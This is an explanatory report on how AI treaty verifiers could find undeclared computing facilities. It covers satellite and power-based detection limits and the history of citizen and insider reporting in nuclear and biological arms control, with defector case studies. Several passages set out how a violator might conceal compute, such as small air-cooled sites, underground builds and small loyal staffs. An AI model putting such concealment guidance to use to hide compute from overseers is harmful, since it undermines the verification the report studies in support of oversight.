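# Citizen and insider reporting as ways to expose hidden computing projects

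## What is a hidden computing project, and how could people expose one?

A hidden computing project is a large computing facility, or a large use of one, that its operator did not declare despite being required to by national law or an international agreement. Researchers have proposed several agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, largely by controlling the hardware that trains and runs them. These agreements depend on a complete count of that hardware. The verifier is the state or international body that checks the count, and the inspected party, which some papers call the "prover", is the state or company whose compliance is in question. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calls undeclared facilities "dark compute" and treats detecting them as a central difficulty for any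 such agreement.

### What an operator would have to hide

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI systems. The computers contain AI chips, which perform many simple calculations at once, and sit in cabinets called racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, a common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. That power ends up as heat. Liquid coolant carries it away from the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air. The site also needs a grid connection or its own power plant, as well as backup generators.

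A hidden computing project also needs people. Around 3,000 workers were on site in July 2025 at Stargate Abilene, a very large data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. Teague and colleagues point out that long training runs also require constant hands-on maintenance, with technicians reseating connectors, cleaning optical fibres and swapping failed links.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI currently estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million and that its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts.

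As a rough rule, each H100-equivalent draws one kilowatt, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. Some estimates are higher. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 actual H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 when they include network switches and other equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a given computing capacity will need less power and cooling over time.

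### Why hide it, and how large it would have to be

People might hide a computing project to train a model that the rules forbid, or to run very many copies of an AI system, beyond an agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists disinformation farms, cyber attacks and unsafe research as examples of how those copies could be used. A verifier who examined only the AI products on sale would miss all of these uses.

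How much hardware a violator needs depends on the limit the rule sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them cap the total operations a developer may use to train one model, and the caps range from 10^24 to 10^27, a factor of a thousand. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at peak. If the chips average a third of that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the lowest cap in about two days and the highest in nearly five years. A hundred H100-equivalents would pass the lowest in about six months. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the caps to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous capability requires.

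An operator can break such a rule either by building or keeping a facility that it never declares, or by declaring a facility and lying about what runs there. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks for the verifier, as does *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A rational violator would take the less risky route, so a strong check on one does little good if the other stays open.

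Instruments help more with a declared facility, because the verifier knows where to put them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal most undeclared training runs. The verifier has to find an undeclared facility before it can install a meter there.

### What physical detection can and cannot find

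Big data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had used such images, along with permits, news reports and company statements, to locate sites holding an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90 percent interval: 30 to 79 percent).

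Epoch AI prioritises large sites, covers the United States best, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so the other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden. The 46 percent figure also does not show that a search would catch a determined violator, since much of Epoch AI's work starts from announcements and press coverage, which a secret project would try to avoid.

A project's size greatly affects how easily it can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what scale each detection method stops working. The table shows their findings and adds the higher power estimates for 100,000 H100s.

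| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might see | Prospects for physical detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A major industrial site with extensive cooling | Good; hiding it is difficult but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A modest building with an unusually large cooling plant | Mostly good, unless the operator conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A commercial building with ordinary-looking chillers | Poor |
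| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container | No distinguishing feature |

The drop is mainly due to cooling. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Operators with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

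Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce steady loads. A 100-kilowatt load does not stand out among those of millions of mid-size commercial customers. An operator with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records.

The 10-megawatt threshold is uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in images. The program recognised every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but only four were below. Intelligence agencies may well be better at detecting smaller sites. However, some large sites may be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans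 outside.

Searching a country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rates satellite images highly for following construction at a known site but poorly for discovering sites, because even the largest buildings can look too generic to identify.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, but an operator might build underground or disguise it as another kind of industry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not fully rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size hard to hide. They also call this kind of concealment under-investigated. They estimate a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster by tracing chips to their owners, which leaves roughly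 a million chips unaccounted for.

Other physical signals may extend the limits of detection. For example, *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure exhaust gases from the gas power plant that serves Colossus 2. That site is nearly a gigawatt, about a hundred times the size at which ordinary satellite images begin to fail.

Even when a search finds a site, images of its roof do not reveal which chips are inside or what they are computing, and Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a site that it has mapped in detail. Some of the people who work at these sites have this information and could report it.

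### The human channels

Personnel-based verification means checking compliance through people rather than through hardware or imagery. Baker and colleagues divide it into whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work.

Insider reporting, or whistleblowing, is disclosure by someone who works on the project or for one of its suppliers. A verifier can encourage insiders to report by offering confidential contact points, legal protection, and a reward programme that pays them a share of any penalty resulting from their report.

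Interviews can expose a violation that staff would prefer to hide. Inspectors question employees and compare their answers, and people who have agreed on a false story may struggle to tell it consistently.

Human intelligence is what an intelligence service learns from people, such as recruited sources and defectors. Unlike a formal interview programme, it does not need the inspected party's cooperation.

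Outsiders may also notice signs of a hidden project. Wasil and colleagues count local residents among the potential whistleblowers, and open-source researchers investigate from a distance with public records, news, social media and commercial images. In Memphis, for example, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, but in April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The photographs exposed a breach at a known site, which is much easier than finding a secret one. Baker and colleagues rank open-source research as a supplement to the other channels because a careful operator can evade it.

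Societal verification is reporting by citizens and employees on their own state's conduct. The physicist Joseph Rotblat championed it for nuclear disarmament. It overlaps with personnel-based verification but does not include spies.

These channels all assume that a large group of people will find it hard to keep a secret. In a simple model, each person who knows the secret has a probability p, the leak rate, of disclosing it in a given year. If n people know and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses it within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a disclosure is about 63 percent a year when 1,000 people know and about 1 percent when ten do.

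Real staff are not chosen at random, and they do not decide independently whether to report. A violator would pick loyal people, watch them closely and tell most of them as little as possible, which would lower p, the chance that each person reports, or n, the number of people who know enough to report. A disclosure must also reach a verifier who believes it.

Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a data centre from satellites, for instance by putting it underground, would probably require more accomplices than building it in the open, and every accomplice is a potential source. Human reporting could therefore be most useful to a verifier where satellite imagery fails. This advantage is smaller for smaller facilities, however. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small among the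 ways to evade whistleblowers.

Until recently, a violator who wanted a large facility needed a large staff, but AI systems now do a growing share of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI replaced all the engineers, a project would still involve some people, including its leaders and the workers who build and maintain the data centre. It is much less certain how few people could run a large facility and whether any of them would reveal it.

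## Why did arms controllers want citizens to report on their own governments, and why has no disarmament treaty required it?

Nuclear arms controllers faced the problem of hidden facilities long before anyone worried about undeclared computing, and some wanted citizens and scientists to help solve it. On 22 September 1945, less than seven weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard spoke at a University of Chicago conference on atomic energy control. He already had misgivings about the proposals that a group he led had drafted the day before. Szilard (1945) argued that inspectors and international institutions were not enough, and that scientists and engineers everywhere needed immunity if they reported a violation.

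His "Bill of Rights" would have let any of them claim a status outside their own government's jurisdiction. Every country would also have had to revoke its espionage laws as far as they protected scientific and engineering secrets. Szilard wanted governments to do this all at once because he feared they would lose their nerve if they went step by step. He returned to inspection in a 1946 essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that civil society should help monitor nuclear treaties to that essay.

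### Looking for violations in people

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) made the fullest early argument for having citizens report on their own governments. Seymour Melman edited this study of how to enforce a ban on producing major weapons, and he found two weaknesses in the inspection of physical things. A violator could switch to a technology that bypassed the inspectors' checkpoints, or make a secret site look normal. In one case he cited, people made small arms inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad the inspectors would not go in.

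A violator would still need workers. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the larger countries. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million, which at $5 an hour represented 400,000 hours of labour, or 200 working years. The whole force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 working years, spread over almost every industrial trade, and a single defector could reveal that it existed.

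Melman called his remedy "inspection by the people". Treaties would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would have airtime and newspaper space to explain what to look for, such as parts made to unusual precision or military work in a university workshop. People would report by post. Inspectors would constantly mail test letters from all over the country, and any that disappeared or showed signs of tampering would point to a violation. The inspectorate would automatically protect anyone who reported, and might help them leave the country.

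According to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), Lewis Bohn, who wrote a 1956 RAND Corporation memorandum on the subject, reached much the same idea independently. Bohn relied more on criminal law. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) quotes his proposal that every government make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a known violation from the control agency. Governments would also have to publicise this law, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Bohn favoured financial rewards and suggested telephone offices from which people could report anonymously even if the government tapped the lines. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the general approach as a search for violations "in people, not in places".

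The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote similar provisions into *World Peace Through World Law*, their draft revision of the United Nations Charter. The text that Rotblat reproduces requires anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding people who report violations and for granting them and their families asylum. No nation could directly or indirectly penalise a person or organisation for reporting.

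### Szilard's game

By 1961 Szilard was considering rewards as well as immunity. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) imagined an American president explaining on television that the government meant to keep the treaty but that over-zealous agencies might be breaking it. Citizens would have a patriotic duty to look for hidden bombs and report them to an International Control Commission. Anyone who exposed a major violation would receive a tax-free million dollars and could take the money abroad. In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, published the same year, the accused government pays the award and gets it back if the information proves false.

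Szilard saw that people would soon stop looking if there was nothing to find, so he proposed that the government hide real bombs. Committees of three to seven people would each hide one bomb or rocket. They could lie, cheat and threaten people to keep it hidden, and they would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salaries for as long as nobody found it. The government would give the Commission a description of each hiding place in a sealed, numbered envelope, mixed in with similar envelopes that held blank paper. When a citizen found a bomb, the government would identify the matching envelope, and a bomb without one would be a violation.

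Other countries could open a random sample of envelopes to estimate how many bombs were in the game, and so how long one usually stayed hidden. Suppose, for example, that there were 1,000 envelopes and 10 of the 50 opened contained a description. About 200 bombs would then be in the game. If citizens had found 150 of them within a year, the chance of finding any one bomb in that time would be about 75 percent.

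Szilard reasoned that a bomb hidden outside the game would be as easy to find as one hidden as part of it. This is doubtful, since a government planning a real violation could choose its most loyal people and imprison anyone who talked. The game would still have given other countries a measured rate of detection, which none of the other proposals offered.

### Would people report?

Melman's study also included an opinion poll. In March 1958 the sociologist William Evan had interviewers question 3,629 people in six countries, mostly through George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates. The interviewers asked whether people favoured a worldwide body to inspect for nuclear weapons and missiles, whether they favoured requiring everyone to report secret production, and whether they would report it themselves.

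| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

In the United States, support rose from the first question to the third, although Evan had expected it to fall because each question required more of the respondent. Some Americans opposed inspection because they did not trust the Russians, but many said they would report because people should obey the law. This is some evidence for Bohn's view that a legal duty would change behaviour. Scientists and engineers, who would be the most likely to recognise a secret weapons project, were also more willing to report than everyone else (84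 percent compared with 69 percent), although the poll included only 51 of them.

The samples were uneven. In Japan 43 percent of respondents were college graduates, and in India only 61 of the 250 were women. Evan could not poll the Soviet Union. Portnoy found a more serious fault in the third question, which asked about "someone" in the country who was secretly making weapons. Respondents may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own government, which was the case that mattered. Portnoy also cites a 1964 Norwegian survey that found overwhelming support for the idea.

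Evan warned that opinions about a new and hypothetical duty might not predict what people would do. In a large project, though, the share of people who would actually report could be far lower than the poll suggested and still make a report likely. If each person had a one in a hundred chance of reporting in a given year, at least one report would be almost certain among 1,000 people, but only about 10 percent likely among ten.

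### Rotblat's right and duty

The idea of citizen reporting dropped out of debate during the 1960s. Joseph Rotblat, a co-founder of the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, revived it in a 1992 paper that introduced the term "societal verification". The Cold War had just ended, and inspectors had recently discovered that Iraq had done undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly outside the scope of routine inspections.

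Rotblat wrote that governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective for non-nuclear weapons. But under a complete nuclear ban, a state that kept even a few weapons could blackmail the others, so the margin for error had to be close to zero. He did not expect instruments and inspectors to achieve that without help from the public.

Rotblat described two models. In citizens' reporting, members of the public tell an international authority about violations they happen to discover. In whistleblowing, people in the relevant industries and scientific fields watch for violations more systematically. This group includes scientists who notice that a colleague has joined a secret project, as well as the project's own staff and suppliers. Rotblat suggested that scientific organisations keep a register of experts and look for people who changed jobs or stopped publishing.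 They could also watch for institutions that hired more young scientists than their declared work required, or that bought certain equipment in bulk.

Rotblat argued that reporting must be both a right and a duty, set out in a treaty clause that each member state would write into national law. The right would stop the state from punishing people who told an international body about a secret programme. Because reporting would also be a legal duty, it would be harder to see these people as traitors to their country. Rotblat was less keen than his predecessors on paying people to report. He thought that rewards beyond expenses might encourage false reports, and that people should act from moral obligation.

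### Why governments did not take it up

Rotblat was surprised that no treaty had yet required such laws. Al-Sayed and colleagues give two reasons for the idea's decline during the Cold War. The United States worried about spying, and governments secretly developed aircraft and later satellites that could monitor large nuclear sites. Another possible reason is that governments negotiating limits rather than abolition had little need for a measure that would weaken their secrecy laws, since Rotblat considered technical verification good enough for cuts down to a few percent of existing arsenals.

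The most persistent criticism, according to Portnoy, was that no major power would let its citizens decide when to be disloyal. Yet the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly accepted citizen reporting in September 1960, when he told a scientist who asked about it that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". Szilard discussed it with Khrushchev that October and with others in Moscow in December. He concluded that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which its citizens could report, but he was less sure that it would be able to create them. Portnoy thought the only way to find out how governments would respond was to make the proposal.

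Two decades after Rotblat, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, kept his term "societal verification" but dropped citizens' duty to report. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), which came from a working group that included American officials, defined the term as the use, by states or international organisations, of information that individuals and expert communities produce, such as social media posts and analyses of commercial satellite images. It rejected "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies", although it left room for asking volunteers to gather new data. This version requires much less of governments, but it also loses much of what Rotblat wanted, because a careful violator can keep a secret project out of public data more easily than it can hide the project from its own staff.

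Rotblat's version of the idea came up again in 2017, when states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Al-Sayed, Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian call the only nuclear disarmament treaty to date. Glaser, Mian and a colleague had proposed a "Rotblat clause" that set out ways for citizens to take part in verification and protections for those who did. The negotiators did not agree to it. Rotblat thought technology was insufficient to verify a total ban, so a lack of need does not explain the outcome. The objections to citizen reporting may explain more.

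### Loyalty and treason

Rotblat accepted that reporting on colleagues and fellow citizens carries a stigma. But he argued that people already belong to groups within groups, from the family to the nation, and that the larger groups take precedence because they offer more security. Since nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, he wanted people to develop a loyalty to mankind as an extension of their loyalty to the nation. At Princeton University's 2023 workshop on his idea, participants were still discussing how to weigh such a loyalty against obligations to the state.

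Others tried to avoid the conflict. Portnoy thought people would be most willing to report if they believed the treaty served their own country. Szilard's imaginary president makes the same appeal when asking citizens to protect national policy from disobedient officials. Szilard also proposed that, after almost complete disarmament, the United States let foreign governments employ Americans as undercover inspectors. These inspectors would carry badges and be immune from arrest, and the FBI would watch a random sample of them for signs of subversion.

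These appeals work best when the national leadership has not ordered the violation. If it has, citizens are legally required to report what officials tell them to keep quiet about. Portnoy expected most people in that position to do nothing, especially if circumstances had changed so that the violation seemed justified. He also could not see how an outside body would deliver a reward or enforce a right to leave if the government was hostile.

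All the protection clauses have a weakness, because they rely on the accused state to keep its promise to protect reporters. Portnoy answered that any sign of a government suppressing reporters would be evidence of a violation, and that the international authority could make informal spot checks. A government might then hesitate to put a reporter on trial. Portnoy conceded that nothing could stop people fearing quieter reprisals or rejection by their neighbours.

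### Closed societies and small groups

People in a dictatorship have more to fear and fewer ways to communicate. Melman expected little help from Soviet citizens and thought inspectors there would have to do almost all the work. Rotblat answered with the example of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join after most of the world had signed, other states would assume it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined and accepted international monitoring offices on its territory, reporting would be easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

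However, an office in the capital does not help workers who do not know what they are building. Portnoy noted that the Soviet system gave even high officials only part of the picture, so few of the people contributing to a violation might recognise it. Citizen reporting would therefore probably expose violations more readily in open countries than in closed ones, and an open country could reasonably object to that.

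Portnoy's own proposal took account of this imbalance. He applied citizen reporting to a ban on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, which satellites could not count. Assurance about the Soviet Union would come mainly from a ban on tests, which other countries could detect from a distance, and assurance about the United States would come mainly from its public budgets and debates. Reports from citizens would add some confidence on both sides.

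The number of people who would know about a violation also depends on what the treaty forbids. Portnoy imagined an agreement that froze each superpower at a little over 1,000 nuclear launchers on land and a little over 500 at sea. He thought neither could build enough extra weapons to upset that balance without many thousands of its citizens finding out. But if a treaty banned all nuclear weapons, a small group of scientists and politicians might violate it with three or four warheads in suitcases.

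Melman asked three teams to devise ways of evading his system, and one described weapons that as few as six people could operate. Melman replied that six people could not conduct a military campaign without wider support, but he agreed with the team that a violator would do best to hide existing arms while the treaty was coming into force. Rotblat maintained that even a small secret arsenal would require many specialists. Neither man said how small a workable group could be, although the case for citizen reporting under a total ban depends on that number. A low cap on computing raises the same difficulty.

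### False and planted reports

An international authority might receive more reports than it could investigate. Some would be honest mistakes, and others could come from the violator, who would benefit if the authority wasted its time or lost its credibility. Portnoy looked for a precedent in the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. The Commission had rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government.

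Portnoy suggested a similar filter for arms control. The authority would pass all reports to a rival power, which would compare them with its own intelligence and, he hoped, dismiss most of them. If serious doubts remained, the accused state would have to explain itself and perhaps admit inspectors. It would face sanctions if it could not clear itself or put things right. Portnoy recognised that the rival might learn legitimate military secrets from the reports or demand inspections to spy, so he recommended that governments begin by using citizens' reports only to supplement other methods.

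Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, checked the good faith of everyone who reported, and perhaps punished deliberate lies. These rules would stop many hoaxes, but they conflict with Bohn's plan for anonymous telephone calls. The authority can question people who give their names, but their governments can also find them. Ignoring anonymous reports would therefore exclude some of the people with the most to lose, who may also be the best informed.

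### Attention to the West's rivals

A newer objection, raised at the Princeton workshop, concerns the researchers who now study nuclear sites from public data. Al-Sayed and colleagues observe that most of these researchers work in the United States and Western Europe, where the money, skills and access to satellite images are concentrated. They tend to examine countries that Western governments already distrust. Their findings reach the press and lead to calls for investigation, and investigations raise questions that prompt more research. The countries under scrutiny may come to see demands for transparency as a tool of the powerful.

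The report suggests involving more people, for example by holding a regional conference in Latin America, where Brazil has its own satellite programme, and by including communities that live with uranium mining or nuclear waste. It also notes that human rights investigators have won acceptance for open sources faster than nuclear analysts have, partly because they have clearer standards of evidence and a body of international law to apply.

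Rotblat's original design is less open to this objection because it asks people to report on their own state. A treaty that imposed this duty in Washington, Moscow and Beijing would direct attention to all three governments, although their citizens would not be equally free to report. Al-Sayed and colleagues write that, for advocates of Rotblat's vision, holding one's own government to account is essential, and monitoring without that purpose may increase distrust between countries.

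## How well have insiders, defectors and spies exposed secret weapons programmes?

Melman and Rotblat both expected a large secret project to employ at least one person who would reveal it. Some evidence on this comes from large weapons programmes that several governments have hidden. Technicians, scientists and spies exposed some of these programmes. Their accounts were often accurate, but most came years after the work began.

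The table compares seven programmes. Most of the workforce figures are rough, and "hidden for" is the time from the start of the work to the disclosure described in the next column.

| Programme | People at its peak | Hidden for | Who disclosed it, and why | Did others believe it? | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | About 125,000 | Three years from the public, much less from Soviet intelligence | Soviet spies on the staff, mostly out of communist sympathy | Yes, after early suspicion | Agreement between separate sources |
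| Israel's Dimona | About 2,700 | About 20 years | A disillusioned former technician | Yes, after weeks of checks | Photographs and technical details |
| Soviet biological weapons | 60,000–65,000 | About 16 years | Two senior scientists who turned against the work | Yes, by Britain and the United States | Site visits and a presidential admission |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 10,000–27,000 | About 10 years | Officials who fled after the 1991 war | Yes | Equipment and documents that inspectors found |
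| Iraq's biological weapons | No reliable figure | About 20 years | The government, under pressure from inspectors and a defection | Only in part | Documents from a farm |
| Iran's Natanz plant | No reliable figure | About two years | American intelligence in private, then an exile group in public | Yes | Satellite images, then inspection |
| South Africa's bombs | A few hundred | Nearly 20 years | The president, after dismantling them | Yes, after inspections | Plant records and site visits |

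### Years of silence from thousands of staff

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging case for anyone who hopes that workers will report secret projects. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then created Biopreparat to develop them under cover of civilian biotechnology. Christopher Davis, who worked for British defence intelligence and helped to debrief the programme's first defector, estimates in *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its height, and that military facilities employed about 15,000 more. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (Alibek, 1999), Biopreparat's former first deputy director put the total at more than 60,000.

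Many of these people knew what they were part of, since their security clearances identified it as a biological weapons programme. If the workforce averaged 30,000 over the 16 years before the first defection, in 1989, its members worked 480,000 person-years. With a one in a thousand chance per person per year of telling a Western government, about 480 of them would have done so. The true rate was clearly far lower, even allowing for earlier sources that may still be secret, though most of the staff had no safe way to reach a foreign official.

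Even the people who ran Biopreparat knew about only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions. Much of what they knew about military plans came from army scientists who talked too freely at work or while relaxing.

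The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb, and nobody who did know told the public before the attack on Hiroshima. Rotblat himself worked at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos and left on moral grounds late in 1944. He kept his reasons to himself at the authorities' request, and his colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

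Experts who spoke to the press in September 1991 suggested that Iraq's nuclear workforce before that year's Gulf War was 10,000 or more, while *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) put it at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next door to Iraq's declared sites, which were being inspected throughout by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks that states keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons.

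South Africa needed only a few hundred people at a time to build six nuclear bombs, and none of them exposed the programme. President F. W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993, after the state had dismantled the weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders had strongly suspected the programme, but no foreign government could say how many bombs South Africa had until de Klerk announced the number. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert, and the resulting diplomatic pressure stopped them.

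### Who talked, and when

The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the American public far better than from the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both approached Soviet intelligence out of political conviction and described the design of the plutonium bomb while still working at Los Alamos. They wanted to inform another state, and would probably not have written to a newspaper or an international inspectorate. An intelligence service can therefore get information from some insiders who would not use a public reporting channel.

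Most of the other sources disclosed what they knew only after leaving. Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician in Machon 2, an underground plant at Dimona that made parts for Israel's nuclear weapons. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), published in the *Sunday Times*, reports that Dimona made him redundant in November 1985 along with 180 others. Security officers were already concerned about his contacts with Arab students, but he had smuggled in a camera and taken more than 60 photographs. He went to Australia, where the newspaper found him.

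Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a visit to France in 1989. Soviet officials had justified their programme as a response to a secret American one, but Alibek found no sign of it when he toured American facilities in December 1991. He left for the United States in 1992. The Iraqi nuclear officials fled after their country lost a war.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. He escaped to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud within the ruling family. He told United Nations officials that he wanted Iraq to "return to normal". Six months later he went back to Iraq, and members of his clan killed him within days.

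A state that controls who may leave can delay disclosure for years, and by the time a source gets out, some of the information will be old. Sources remain at risk abroad. Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him before his story appeared, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

### Suspicion without detail

In several of these cases outsiders already suspected that a programme existed, and the insider showed them how big it was or how it worked. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from a decade before Vanunu's disclosure in which 62 percent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb and 4 percent thought it did not. Weapons scientists used Vanunu's evidence to estimate that Israel had assembled 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times as many as outsiders had thought.

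Pasechnik's account caused a similar revision, showing that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Western governments had received earlier warnings. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how a Russian-language magazine reported an explosion at the facility that November, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Outside experts argued over the cause for years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992.

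Davis blames the slow response on "nuclear blindness", a belief among Western officials that only nuclear weapons mattered. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, governments closed intelligence desks and moved experts to other work. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he said that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues were sure the Soviets had a substantial programme, but met scepticism whenever they said so. They lacked the detail to substantiate it until Pasechnik arrived. By April 1990 the British and American ambassadors were confronting the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The public found out later, and The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name.

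Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used in the 1940s. American analysts had also ruled out this method because it seemed too slow and wasteful for a modern programme. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), an engineer who defected after the war revealed that Iraq had been building calutrons at sites that had escaped both bombing and detection. Analysts who search only for the technology they expect will miss this sort of programme, but someone who works on it knows which technology it uses.

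### Telling inspectors where to look

Insider information was most useful when inspectors could act on it. In September 1991 a defector told them which office building in Baghdad, and which room, held Iraq's nuclear documents. The inspectors seized the papers. Iraqi forces then surrounded them in the car park for four days, but the inspectors got some of the information out while they were still trapped.

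Kamel's defection worked less directly. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission disarming Iraq, had already concluded that Iraq's biological weapons programme was large, although Iraq claimed to have done only limited research. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the sequence of events. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and on 4 August it repeated the denial in what it called a complete disclosure. Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

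On 20 August an Iraqi general sent UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the inspectors found boxes holding well over half a million pages, as well as microfiches, computer disks and prohibited parts. Iraq had claimed for years that it had destroyed all such records. When UNSCOM's chemical experts confronted Iraq with evidence from the boxes, it admitted to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX.

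Iraq made its biggest admissions before UNSCOM first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, presumably because it assumed he would talk and wanted to blame him for the concealment. An inspected party may confess first if it fears an insider will disclose what it has hidden, so a verifier has a reason to publicise the insider's departure.

The inspectors had a mixed record before Kamel fled. A later United Nations statement (1995) said that Iraq's admissions about biological weapons and VX confirmed what UNSCOM had long believed from its own work. But according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM had reported in June that the remaining doubts about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest a pattern of concealment. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, also cites a former official's account that inspectors in 1994 judged the al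 Hakam site unsuitable for making biological weapons. Al Hakam was Iraq's main anthrax factory, and the inspectors had misjudged it despite their training and wide powers.

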